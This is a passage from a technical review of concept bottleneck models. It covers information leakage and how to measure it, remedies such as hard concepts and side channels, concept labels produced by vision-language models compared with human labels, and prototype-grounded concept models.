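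The paper found sequential models to be about as good as the oracle, and explained that their extractor learns the concepts before the class labels are used, so training gives it no incentive to encode the class. But the sequential models had slightly lower errors than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts. A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that information leaks even without such an incentive.

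Researchers trained an extractor to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers then trained a second network to tell odd from even using the extractor's two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

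The probabilities help because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present when the height is above zero. The clusters at −2 and 1 belong to one class and those at −1 and 2 to the other, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help to predict the class. But an extractor that applied the usual logistic function to the height would output about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which identify the class. In the experiment, a simple classifier reached 85.6% accuracy with the probabilities and 49.5% with the rounded values.

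A model can classify well even from concepts that mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated each as a concept, present on one side and absent on the other. With ten concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 82.7% accuracy when given the predicted probabilities and 73.3% when given the yes-or-no labels. With a hundred, the figures rose to 92.4% and 78.3%. The yes-or-no labels contain no leaked information, since each records only its own concept, so the network's accuracy with them comes from the random concepts alone.

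Leakage can also make up for a concept that is missing from the list. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, an example belonged to the class if at least two of three independent concepts were present. Knowing only two of the concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the class whenever those two disagree. A jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts was more than 90% accurate, and each unit also predicted the missing concept well above chance. The researchers added an unlabelled third unit, hoping it would take over the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably.

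Concept whitening did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated dimensions can still be related. If $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, for example, $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated, although $u$ determines $u^2$. In a whitened network for digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any of the latent dimensions, including those aligned with other concepts.

A model may also learn only one of two highly correlated concepts and use it to predict the other, as Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*. They got promising early results by training a separate model for each concept and changing the weight of images that show only one of the two concepts.

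### Why a low concept weight makes leakage worse

In joint training, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the concept loss, leakage pays off whenever it lowers the class loss by more than it adds to the weighted concept loss. In the yellow-wing example, a model without leakage might output 0.99 for both species. Its concept loss would be only 0.010, but it could only guess the species, for a class loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the average concept loss is 0.308, but the class loss falls to 0.049. Leakage therefore lowers the total if

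$$0.049 + 0.308\lambda < 0.693 + 0.010\lambda,$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ below about 2.2. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the extra concept loss costs almost nothing.

A higher $\lambda$ mostly makes the leaked signal smaller. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.97 would increase the concept loss by only 0.010, and a class layer with weights fifteen times as large could separate the species as well as before. This would still lower the total loss until $\lambda$ reached about 63.

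Havasi and colleagues trained several models on CUB. *Soft* models give the class predictor the concept probabilities, and *hard* models give it only yes-or-no values. A photograph counts as correct in the concept column only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
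| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the joint model identified 82.1% of the birds even though it almost never got every concept right. This measure of concept accuracy is strict, since a model that independently got each of the 112 concepts wrong 3% of the time would get them all right on only about 3% of photographs. But the same pattern appeared in a hospital task, where models predicted a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 lowered concept accuracy from 38.7% to 32.1% and left the accuracy of the score almost unchanged.

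In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a direct measure of leakage on jointly trained models with different values of $\lambda$. They report that the measure behaved as expected, but describe the experiments as preliminary.

### Hard concepts and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value. In the yellow-wing example, both species then get a value of 1, and the class predictor can't distinguish them. However, rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. If poor light makes a wing's colour hard to judge, the value passed to the class predictor should reflect that.

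Lockhart and colleagues try to keep the uncertainty without the leakage. They run the extractor many times, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off, then round each result and average the rounded values. In a test where the concept was uncertain for only one class, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with ordinary rounding to 95.2%. In the test with four clusters, where the concept was clear, accuracy stayed at chance. Averaging the unrounded values instead brought the leakage back.

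Havasi and colleagues draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting class predictions. They train the class predictor on true concept labels, so it can't learn a code based on values like 0.6. But an extractor that predicts each concept separately, like the networks in the discussion of reasoning shortcuts, can't represent "white or yellow, but not both", so some draws will contain both colours or neither. Their *autoregressive* model avoids this by predicting the concepts one after another, each from the photograph and the concepts already drawn.

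On CUB, this model nearly matched the best soft model's accuracy, and became more accurate when its concepts were corrected. The soft joint models became less accurate with corrections, and still misidentified birds when every concept was correct. This model takes longer to train, however. On the hospital task, each pass through the data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage can't fully explain it. The extractors of the soft independent model and the hard model are both trained without class labels, yet the soft one got all concepts right on 48.1% of photographs and the hard one on 68.0%. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, which may account for much of the difference.

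The autoregressive model's 81.4% also needs careful interpretation. Because CUB's labels are class-level, the first few concepts drawn may reveal the species, and the model can then predict the rest from the labels it learned for that species. It got all concepts right almost exactly as often as it got the species right, as expected if it worked this way. Hard concepts prevent the class predictor from using extra information encoded in the probabilities, but they don't ensure that the extractor based its prediction of a white belly on the belly in the image.

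For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. They also estimate how complete the named concepts are:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A score of 1 means that the photograph $x$ adds nothing about the class $y$ once the concepts $c$ are known. On CUB, the side channel brought accuracy up to the level of a soft joint model trained on the same incomplete set of concepts.

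### Measuring leakage

The most direct measure, following the example of the one-concept X-ray models, is how much better one can predict the class from the predicted concepts than from the true ones. Debole and colleagues report a gap of this kind as LEAK. A positive gap shows that the predicted values carry extra information about the class, but it doesn't show which units carry it.

Makonnen and colleagues express the same idea in terms of uncertainty. If $\hat{c}$ are the predicted concepts, leakage is

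$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

$H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the class given the true concepts, and $H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$ is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and their predicted values. In the yellow-wing example, if both species are equally common, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the predicted value removes it, so the leakage is one bit. Researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on $c$ and another on both $\hat{c}$ and $c$, then comparing their losses. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly followed the true amount. However, they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

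Both measures fail on the usual version of CUB, where the true concepts already determine the class. $H(y \mid c)$ is zero there, so the predicted values can't add any information about the class, however much a single unit carries. The X-ray results show a milder form of this problem. With all ten concepts, the oracle's error was 0.16 and the joint model's was 0.42, so the joint model no longer beat the oracle, although nothing suggests that its units had stopped leaking.

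Measures for individual units avoid this problem. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two kinds that earlier researchers distinguished. *Task leakage* occurs if a unit contains more information about the class than its true concept does, and *inter-concept leakage* if it contains more information about another concept:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

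The comparison with true concepts matters because white bellies and white throats may occur together in nature. If they do, a unit for one should predict the other to some extent.

The *Oracle Impurity Score*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for inter-concept leakage. For every pair of concepts, one trains a small classifier to predict concept $j$ from unit $i$ and records its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These values form a matrix $\hat{\Pi}$. Repeating the procedure with the true concepts as inputs gives a second matrix $\Pi$, and the score is

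$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\hat{\Pi} - \Pi\big\|_F,$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the three-concept test of Mahinpei and colleagues, even a model with a labelled unit for every concept had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for the wrong concepts. The concepts were independent, so the true labels would give 0.5. These numbers correspond to a score of about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

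*DCI disentanglement*, a measure by Eastwood and Williams, asks whether each unit is useful for predicting only one concept. One fits a model that predicts the true concepts from all the units and looks at how each unit's weights are distributed. If $\bar{b}_{ji}$ is the share of unit $j$'s total weight that goes to concept $i$, the unit's score is

$$D_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i \bar{b}_{ji} \log \bar{b}_{ji}.$$

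A unit with all its weight on one concept scores 1, and a unit with equal weight on all concepts scores 0. With two concepts and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.53. The overall score is an average weighted by each unit's importance. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) uses DCI with a linear model as an indirect measure of alignment, because a linear model can only use simple relationships between units and concepts. Like the Oracle Impurity Score, DCI covers only labelled concepts, so it would not detect a unit that leaked the colour of the water if nobody had annotated the water.

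A unit can have a high leakage score without having a hidden code. If species B usually keeps its wings folded, a probability of 0.6 may be a reasonable estimate, yet it helps to identify the species. A low score can be misleading too. All these measures compare a unit with its concept labels, so a unit that matches the labels exactly has no measurable leakage, even if its prediction is based on the species.

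### Rejecting unfamiliar images and penalising extra information

Marconato and colleagues attribute the result of the experiment with 4s and 5s to a change in the data. If a model learns its concepts only from images of 4s and 5s, nothing in training determines how its units should respond to a 3 or an 8. More labels for 4s and 5s don't help, because the better the units capture the shapes of these digits, the more they may reveal about other digits with similar shapes.

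Their model, GlanceNet, is therefore designed to reject unfamiliar images instead of classifying them. It uses a variational autoencoder with a prototype for each class, and predicts the class only from the latent dimensions trained with concept labels. The other dimensions are used only to reconstruct the image. At test time, GlanceNet rejects an image if its embedding is too far from the prototypes or if the reconstruction is poor. In one example, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because of the distance and an 8 because of the reconstruction.

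Refusing to answer may be the right response to an unfamiliar X-ray, but it doesn't reduce leakage between two familiar species. In that case, GlanceNet relies on its concept labels to align the units. Marconato and colleagues later acknowledged that GlanceNet needs a moderate number of labels and is not sufficient when the true concepts are themselves entangled.

Another approach penalises extra information directly. Suppose the extractor turns an image into a distribution of values $p(z_j \mid x)$ for concept $j$. The penalty

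$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

grows with the difference between this distribution and a reference distribution $q$ that depends only on the concept label. Both species with yellow wings have the same label, so the penalty pushes their values together. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega use this idea, known as an *information bottleneck*, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their title refers to the fact that training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other things.

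If the concepts are incomplete, the penalty removes information that the class predictor needs. It also depends on the labels being right. With CUB's class-level labels, it would push the concept value for a grebe whose belly is under water towards the value for one whose belly is visible. This would suppress uncertainty that a user would want to see.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept sets are usually incomplete, so the image contains information about the class that a model restricted to the concepts can't access, i.e. $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$. Such a model will often be impractical because users care greatly about accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore recommends controlling leakage instead.

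*Benign leakage*, in this account, requires that each unit's representation consist of a part $\bar{C}_i$ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder $R_i$ that does not. Writing $R$ for all the remainders together, the two conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. Under the condition on the left, called *sufficiency*, the remainders contain everything about the class that the concepts lack. The condition on the right, *localization*, means that a concept's own contribution stays in the part that a correction changes. If the remainders contained a second copy of "yellow bill", correcting the official one would add little, and localization would fail.

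To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong class predictions when every concept has its true value. If corrections leave the remainders intact and the class predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, so minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. There is no such proof for localization. The paper hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value is simpler than learning a second copy of it.

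The experiments use CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent model, which has little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units and the new loss identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. Corrections also worked well on this model, but had almost no effect on large hybrid models trained without the new loss. These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections useless. Verghese and colleagues found, however, that with a similar loss, a few corrections may still do harm before the full set is made.

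To test interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. An average of 4.31 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two independent models with different random starting points (4.45). Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01. The hybrid model therefore seems to rely on much the same named concepts as a model without a side channel.

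But this test doesn't cover the kind of leakage in the yellow-wing example. The hybrid model keeps its named units separate from the 500 unlabelled ones, so a good result doesn't show how to interpret a named unit that outputs 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for another. The five largest weights also don't show how much the unlabelled units contribute together. The hybrid model's accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so on at least a quarter of all the photographs, the hybrid model was right and the independent model was wrong. The named concepts probably don't explain the hybrid model's predictions on many of these photographs.

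In another of the paper's experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the new loss but without any loss for predicting concepts. During training, true concept values replaced the outputs of 22 chosen neurons, and the network learned to use them. Corrections then improved its predictions, although the neurons' own outputs matched the concepts only moderately well, with an average AUC of 80.8%. The paper treats this as a sign that the loss encourages localization. It also means that a successful correction shows only that the class predictor can use the supplied value, and the extractor's own value may not mean the same thing. For example, a model can use a birdwatcher's "yellow bill" correctly even if its own "yellow bill" value is unreliable.

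The definition of benign leakage also doesn't limit what else the remainders contain. A text marker on an X-ray could satisfy both conditions if it helped to predict the grade and was not one of the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but sets them aside because all neural networks can learn them. That is reasonable for a paper about leakage, but it leaves out one of the main dangers for a radiologist who wants to know what a prediction is based on.

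The paper's final argument is that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. This confuses explaining the class with explaining the model's prediction. A hard bottleneck with 22 concepts can't fully account for what makes a bird a western grebe, but its 22 values determine the model's prediction. When the prediction is wrong, a user can trace the mistake to a wrong concept, a bad weight or a missing concept. With leakage, the same 22 values may lead to different predictions, and the user can't find out why.

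The defence therefore holds for accuracy and corrections, but it supports the interpretation of a named unit only if the extra information stays outside that unit. Havasi and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement to fix leakage, with hard values for the named concepts and a side channel for everything else. Corrections stayed effective in their models too, except when only one or two groups of concepts had labels. Their model can also run with the side channel switched off, which gives a less accurate prediction based on the named concepts alone.

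## Concept labels and names supplied by vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images paired with text, so it can judge whether a photograph matches a phrase such as "white belly". Researchers use VLMs to label images cheaply. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026), Xie, Xiao and colleagues estimate that a VLM's labels can cost as little as a thousandth as much as people's. Marra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on a VLM's labels may also learn its mistakes.

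### Writing the list and labelling the images

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) first used the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts to label. They prompted it for the features that matter most for recognising each class and, on most datasets, also for things commonly seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases that almost named the class, and phrases that matched no training image well. This left 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet.

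Such filters miss some useless concepts. In published lists for CUB, Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond. Newer projects use stronger models and combine their votes. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, keeps a concept only if at least two of three large language models accept it.

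The next step is to label the images. CLIP, a VLM from 2021, has an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$ whose outputs lie in the same space. The similarity between image $x_i$ and concept description $t_j$ is

$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j).$$

This number has no natural cutoff between "present" and "absent". Other VLMs give direct answers. LLaVA generates a text answer to a question about an image, and Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a description.

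### Label-free CBMs, LaBo and VLG-CBM

The three best-known designs differ in what they do with the VLM's output. A *label-free CBM* starts from a trained network with embedding $f(x)$ and adds a layer that computes the concept values $W_c f(x)$. Training adjusts $W_c$ until each unit's values across the training images follow CLIP's similarities for its concept. If $q$ holds the unit's values and $p$ holds CLIP's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximises

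$$\frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\|q^3\|\,\|p^3\|},$$

where the cube applies to each image's value separately. Cubing makes the highest and lowest values count most. An image that is two standard deviations above average in both lists contributes 64 times as much to the numerator as an image that is one above, instead of four times as much.

Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept whose score on this measure stays below 0.45 on held-out images. The cutoff removes units that don't match CLIP well enough, but it doesn't remove concepts that CLIP gets wrong. The class layer then uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. On CUB, the model reached 74.3% accuracy, against 76.7% for the ordinary network.

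LaBo ("language in a bottle") uses CLIP's similarities as the concept values and trains only the class layer, so CLIP has to process every new photograph. VLG-CBM (vision-language-guided CBM) gets yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, discards doubtful detections, and trains its concept units on the rest much as if people had supplied the labels. It can also add cut-outs of the detected boxes to the training images so that the units depend less on the background.

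### Discovering first and naming afterwards

VLMs can also name units that already exist. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) runs unlabelled images through a network and compares each unit's activations with CLIP's similarity scores between those images and each phrase on a list. The best-matching phrase becomes the unit's name. Network Dissection works in a similar way, but needs images in which people have outlined the concepts.

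*Discover-then-Name* (2024) first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and then names what it has found. Each feature $k$ of the autoencoder has a direction $d_k$ in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so its name can be the phrase that lies closest:

$$\text{name}(k) = \arg\max_t \cos\big(d_k, E_T(t)\big).$$

The method always finds a closest phrase, even if none fits. The evidence for the name also comes from CLIP, the model that produced the features, so it isn't an independent check. A comparison with human labels would be independent, but Debole and colleagues had to leave this method out of their comparison because nobody can specify in advance which concepts it should find.

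Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, name prototypes in a similar way. Their model, PRISM, predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. It computes an embedding $z$ of the text so far, finds the few prototypes $p_i$ most similar to it, and splits $z$ into a weighted sum of these prototypes and a remainder $r$. The last layer $W$ is linear, so the scores of all possible next tokens split in the same way:

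$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i).$$

Each weight $a_i$ is the cosine similarity between $z$ and the prototype. Two training penalties pull the prototypes towards real contexts and real contexts towards the prototypes, much like $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the first prototype network for images. PRISM does not use projection, because a context has one observed continuation but could have had many others.

To name a prototype, Ley and colleagues gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the tokens the prototype favours and summaries of the training contexts that activate it most. They describe the names as an offline convenience for navigating the prototypes, and PRISM doesn't use them to make predictions.

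The evidence for such a name is stronger for how the prototype affects the output than for what activates it. The vector $Wp_i$ gives the prototype's exact effect on the score of every token, up to the factor $a_i$. But a description of what activates the prototype generalises from a few examples, like a name based on a bird prototype's five nearest patches. One could test the description by giving someone only the name and asking them to predict which new texts activate the prototype.

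### How well VLM labels match human labels

Debole and colleagues compared VLM labels with human ones on three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with one object. Its 42 concepts describe the object's size, shape and colour and the colours of the floor and wall, and the task is to detect a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "gray hair", and the task is to predict the person's gender. The third dataset is CUB, with its usual 112 concepts. Every method used the datasets' own concept lists, so differences between generated lists could not affect the results.

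In the table, the first number is precision, the share of the VLM's "present" labels that match the reference labels. The second is recall, the share of the reference "present" labels that the VLM also gave.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

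On Shapes3d, exactly five of the 42 concepts are true of each image, so random labels would have a precision of about 0.12, and LLaVA did no better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the VLMs' training images, since those images must have included ordinary colours and shapes. CLIP's results make it look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used some of the human labels to convert its similarities into yes-or-no answers. On CelebA, the human labels may account for part of the disagreement, as the concepts include subjective ones such as "attractive" and "big nose".

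Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 on CUB look too good. About 20% of CUB's concept labels are "present", so these figures imply that it matched roughly 97% of all labels. Since all photographs of a species share the same labels, such close agreement suggests that it used the species as well as what each photograph shows.

The prompts may explain this, because Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA the image's class before asking about a concept. On CUB, LLaVA could therefore answer using what it had learned about the species in training. They modelled this step on VLG-CBM, so Grounding DINO may have had similar help. If so, its score on CUB is weak evidence of how well it detects the visual features of birds.

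### Right classes from wrong concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained classifiers on these labels. The table shows the class F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by a score for the concepts. The first row is an ordinary CBM trained on human labels, and the second is a CBM trained on LLaVA's answers.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
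| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The concept scores should be read with care. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve (AUC), for which guessing gives 0.5, so the label-free CBM's 0.31 on Shapes3d would be much worse than guessing. But *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports an AUC of 0.72 for the same kind of model on the same data, with the same class score of 0.96.

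The earlier numbers are more consistent with the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores only about the share of images that show the concept. If so, 0.31 is better than chance but far below the 0.99 for human labels. The follow-up also supports the main finding. On CUB, the label-free CBM had a concept AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and a class score of 0.67, close to the 0.69 of the model trained on human labels.

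A classifier can predict the right class from badly named units because the units still carry plenty of information. On Shapes3d, the label-free CBM's "green object" unit also responded to green floors, green walls and several lime-coloured things. CLIP gives each concept one similarity score for the whole image, so a green wall may well raise the score for "green object". On CUB, the encoder had already learned to recognise the species, and 112 different mixtures of its features can identify a bird whatever they are named.

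LEAK measures how much better the predicted concepts reveal the class than the true concepts do. On Shapes3d, it was 0.64 for the label-free CBM and 0.81 for LaBo, compared with 0.18 when human labels were used. On CelebA, it was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA's answers. The prompt may again be partly responsible. If it included the person's gender when asking LLaVA about lipstick and neckties, gender could have influenced every label. But leakage also occurred with human labels on CelebA, where the ordinary CBM scored 0.41.

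DCI disentanglement, which is highest when each unit predicts only one concept, was between 0.74 and 0.99 with human labels. With VLM labels, it was at most 0.39, except for VLG-CBM on CUB (0.60). Across all 75 trained models, it had a strong positive correlation with the concept score.

Debole and colleagues made two choices that put the VLM-based methods at a disadvantage. They switched off the label-free CBM's filters to keep the list of concepts fixed, so their results include units that the original method might have dropped. The fixed list is also shorter than the lists these methods normally use on CUB; LaBo's has more than 2,000 concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists raise class accuracy by retaining more information about the class. But this would not make the concepts more accurate, since Mahinpei and colleagues saw the same improvement with random concepts.

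### What newer annotators do better

By the standards of 2026, the VLMs in this comparison are small or old. Xie and colleagues tested a newer one, Qwen3-VL, on photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 common kinds of object. CLIP's labels had an F1 score of 63%. The smaller version of Qwen3-VL scored 83% when asked a yes-or-no question about each kind of object. A larger version reached 87% by first picking candidates from a list and then checking them one by one. A classifier trained on the resulting labels had a mean average precision of 82.8%, compared with 83.3% for one trained on human labels.

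The form of the question also affects the labels. Qwen3-VL found more objects when it picked them from a list than when it answered separate yes-or-no questions, but it also added objects that were absent and merely suited the scene, such as a bus on a busy street. These errors are especially harmful in concept labels because a classifier trained on them learns to infer a concept from its surroundings. The yes-or-no questions produced fewer of these errors but took about 14 times as much computing time.

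Qwen3-VL did much worse on a dataset with rarer and more ambiguous categories, such as "mask", "tape" and "marker". Many mistakes came from the names, and explaining in the prompt what a name does not refer to helped remove them. For some of these categories, classifiers trained on the VLM's labels did better than those trained on human labels. Xie and colleagues attribute this to human error.

Recognising objects is easier than judging their properties. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash identified CUB's colour attributes with 47% accuracy and its pattern attributes with 56%. It got belly colour right 62% of the time but wing colour only 29%. These accuracies can't be compared with the precision and recall above, and the reference labels contain errors. On clothing, *Can GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Predict Fine-Grained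 Fashion Product Attributes?* (2025) reports an F1 score of 57% for the same model. Gemini 2.0 Flash has had several successors, so current models probably do better on both tasks.

### Adding a few human labels

*Concepts Worth Having* combines a VLM's embedding with a small number of human labels. In its method, VH-CBM, people label the concepts in some images, and a *Gaussian process* for each concept extends those labels to images with similar embeddings, without using the VLM's predictions of which concepts are present. The Gaussian processes also estimate their uncertainty, and people can use these estimates to choose which concepts to label next.

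With 340 labelled images from Shapes3d, less than 1% of the training set, the concept AUC rose to 0.95, compared with 0.72 for the label-free CBM. Both methods used CLIP, so CLIP's embedding separates most of these concepts, and much of the label-free CBM's error comes from matching text to images. As with the identified units discussed earlier, a few labels can then help a lot.

The improvement was even larger on photographs of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven diagnoses. The three VLM-based models had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, little or no better than guessing, while VH-CBM reached 0.88 with CLIP's embedding.

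On CUB, VH-CBM scored 0.92 with CLIP and 0.94 with DINOv3, an encoder trained without text. But 340 randomly chosen photographs would include about four fifths of the 200 species, so here too the method may recognise a bird's species and copy that species' class-level labels.

### What a correct label leaves open

Better VLMs should remove many of the errors described so far, such as listing songs as concepts when photographs can't capture them, misjudging wing colours and confusing ambiguous names. They could also label each photograph separately, so that a swimming grebe would no longer be labelled white-bellied. But correct labels don't ensure that a network links a concept to the right part of the image. Even when Saralajew and colleagues trained a network on people's per-image labels, its scores for concepts about the body still peaked away from the correct part more often than not.

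The class layer may also make little use of what the labels mean. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass their bottleneck entirely. The label-free CBM's formula shows how this could happen. It computes class scores as $W_F W_c f(x)$, where $W_F$ is the class layer. Suppose there are at least as many concepts as latent dimensions and no latent dimension gets lost in $W_c$. Then some matrix $W_c^{+}$ satisfies $W_c^{+} W_c = I$. For any linear classifier $V$ on the original embedding, the choice $W_F = V W_c^{+}$ gives

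$$W_F W_c f(x) = V f(x).$$

The bottleneck then has no effect on the prediction, whether its labels are right, wrong or random. This can happen in the label-free CBM for ImageNet, which has more concepts (4,505) than embedding dimensions (2,048). Its limit of 25 to 35 concepts per class makes an exact copy of $V$ unlikely, but doesn't ensure that the chosen units respond to the concepts they are named after.

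To find out what a trained unit responds to, researchers need images in which a concept changes and the species does not. *SUB* (2025) produces them with an image generator. Its prompts describe birds with one attribute taken from another species, such as a western grebe with the solid tail of a gray catbird, and people check whether the attribute is visible and whether the bird still resembles its species. The generator may alter other features too, so a change in the "solid tail" unit's value doesn't prove that the unit responds to the tail. But if the unit gives the altered grebe the same value as an ordinary one, it is probably not responding to the tail.

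## Tying each concept to image regions and labelled prototypes

A concept label records that a photograph shows a white belly, but not where the belly is or what a white belly looks like. Researchers have tried to add this information by giving each concept a set of labelled pictures, marking the relevant regions in training images, and letting people correct the prototypes of a trained network.

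### A picture and a concept list for each prototype

Colamonaco and colleagues combine prototypes with concept labels in a *prototype-grounded concept model* (PGCM). Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the model can predict a concept only through prototypes whose list includes it.

A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, nose and lips of a face. It blacks out everything else, so the encoder sees each part alone. The encoder turns a part into an embedding $z$, and the model compares $z$ with the embedding $e_j$ of every prototype to compute a weight for each:

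$$q_j = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, e_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, e_k))}.$$

The weights $q_j$ add up to 1. If $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability of concept $l$ on prototype $j$'s list, the model predicts concept $l$ for this part with probability $\sum_j q_j \pi_{jl}$. It rounds every probability to "present" or "absent" before predicting the class, which prevents leakage through intermediate values.

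Suppose one part is the head of a western grebe and there are three prototypes, A, B and C. The list for A is "yellow bill, white throat, red eye", for B only "red eye", and for C only "white throat". If the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.3 for the yellow bill, 0.4 for the white throat and 0.9 for the red eye, so the model predicts only the red eye. If a birdwatcher then corrects "yellow bill" to "present", the model can rule out every prototype that disagrees. That leaves only A, so the white throat is corrected to "present" as well. But on photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are less strongly related, correcting concepts one at a time worked better.

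The pictures and lists form the *concept alignment table*, which also defines each concept. If only two prototypes have "red" on their list, then "red" means "looks like one of these two pictures". A user can check whether the picture in each row shows the listed concepts.

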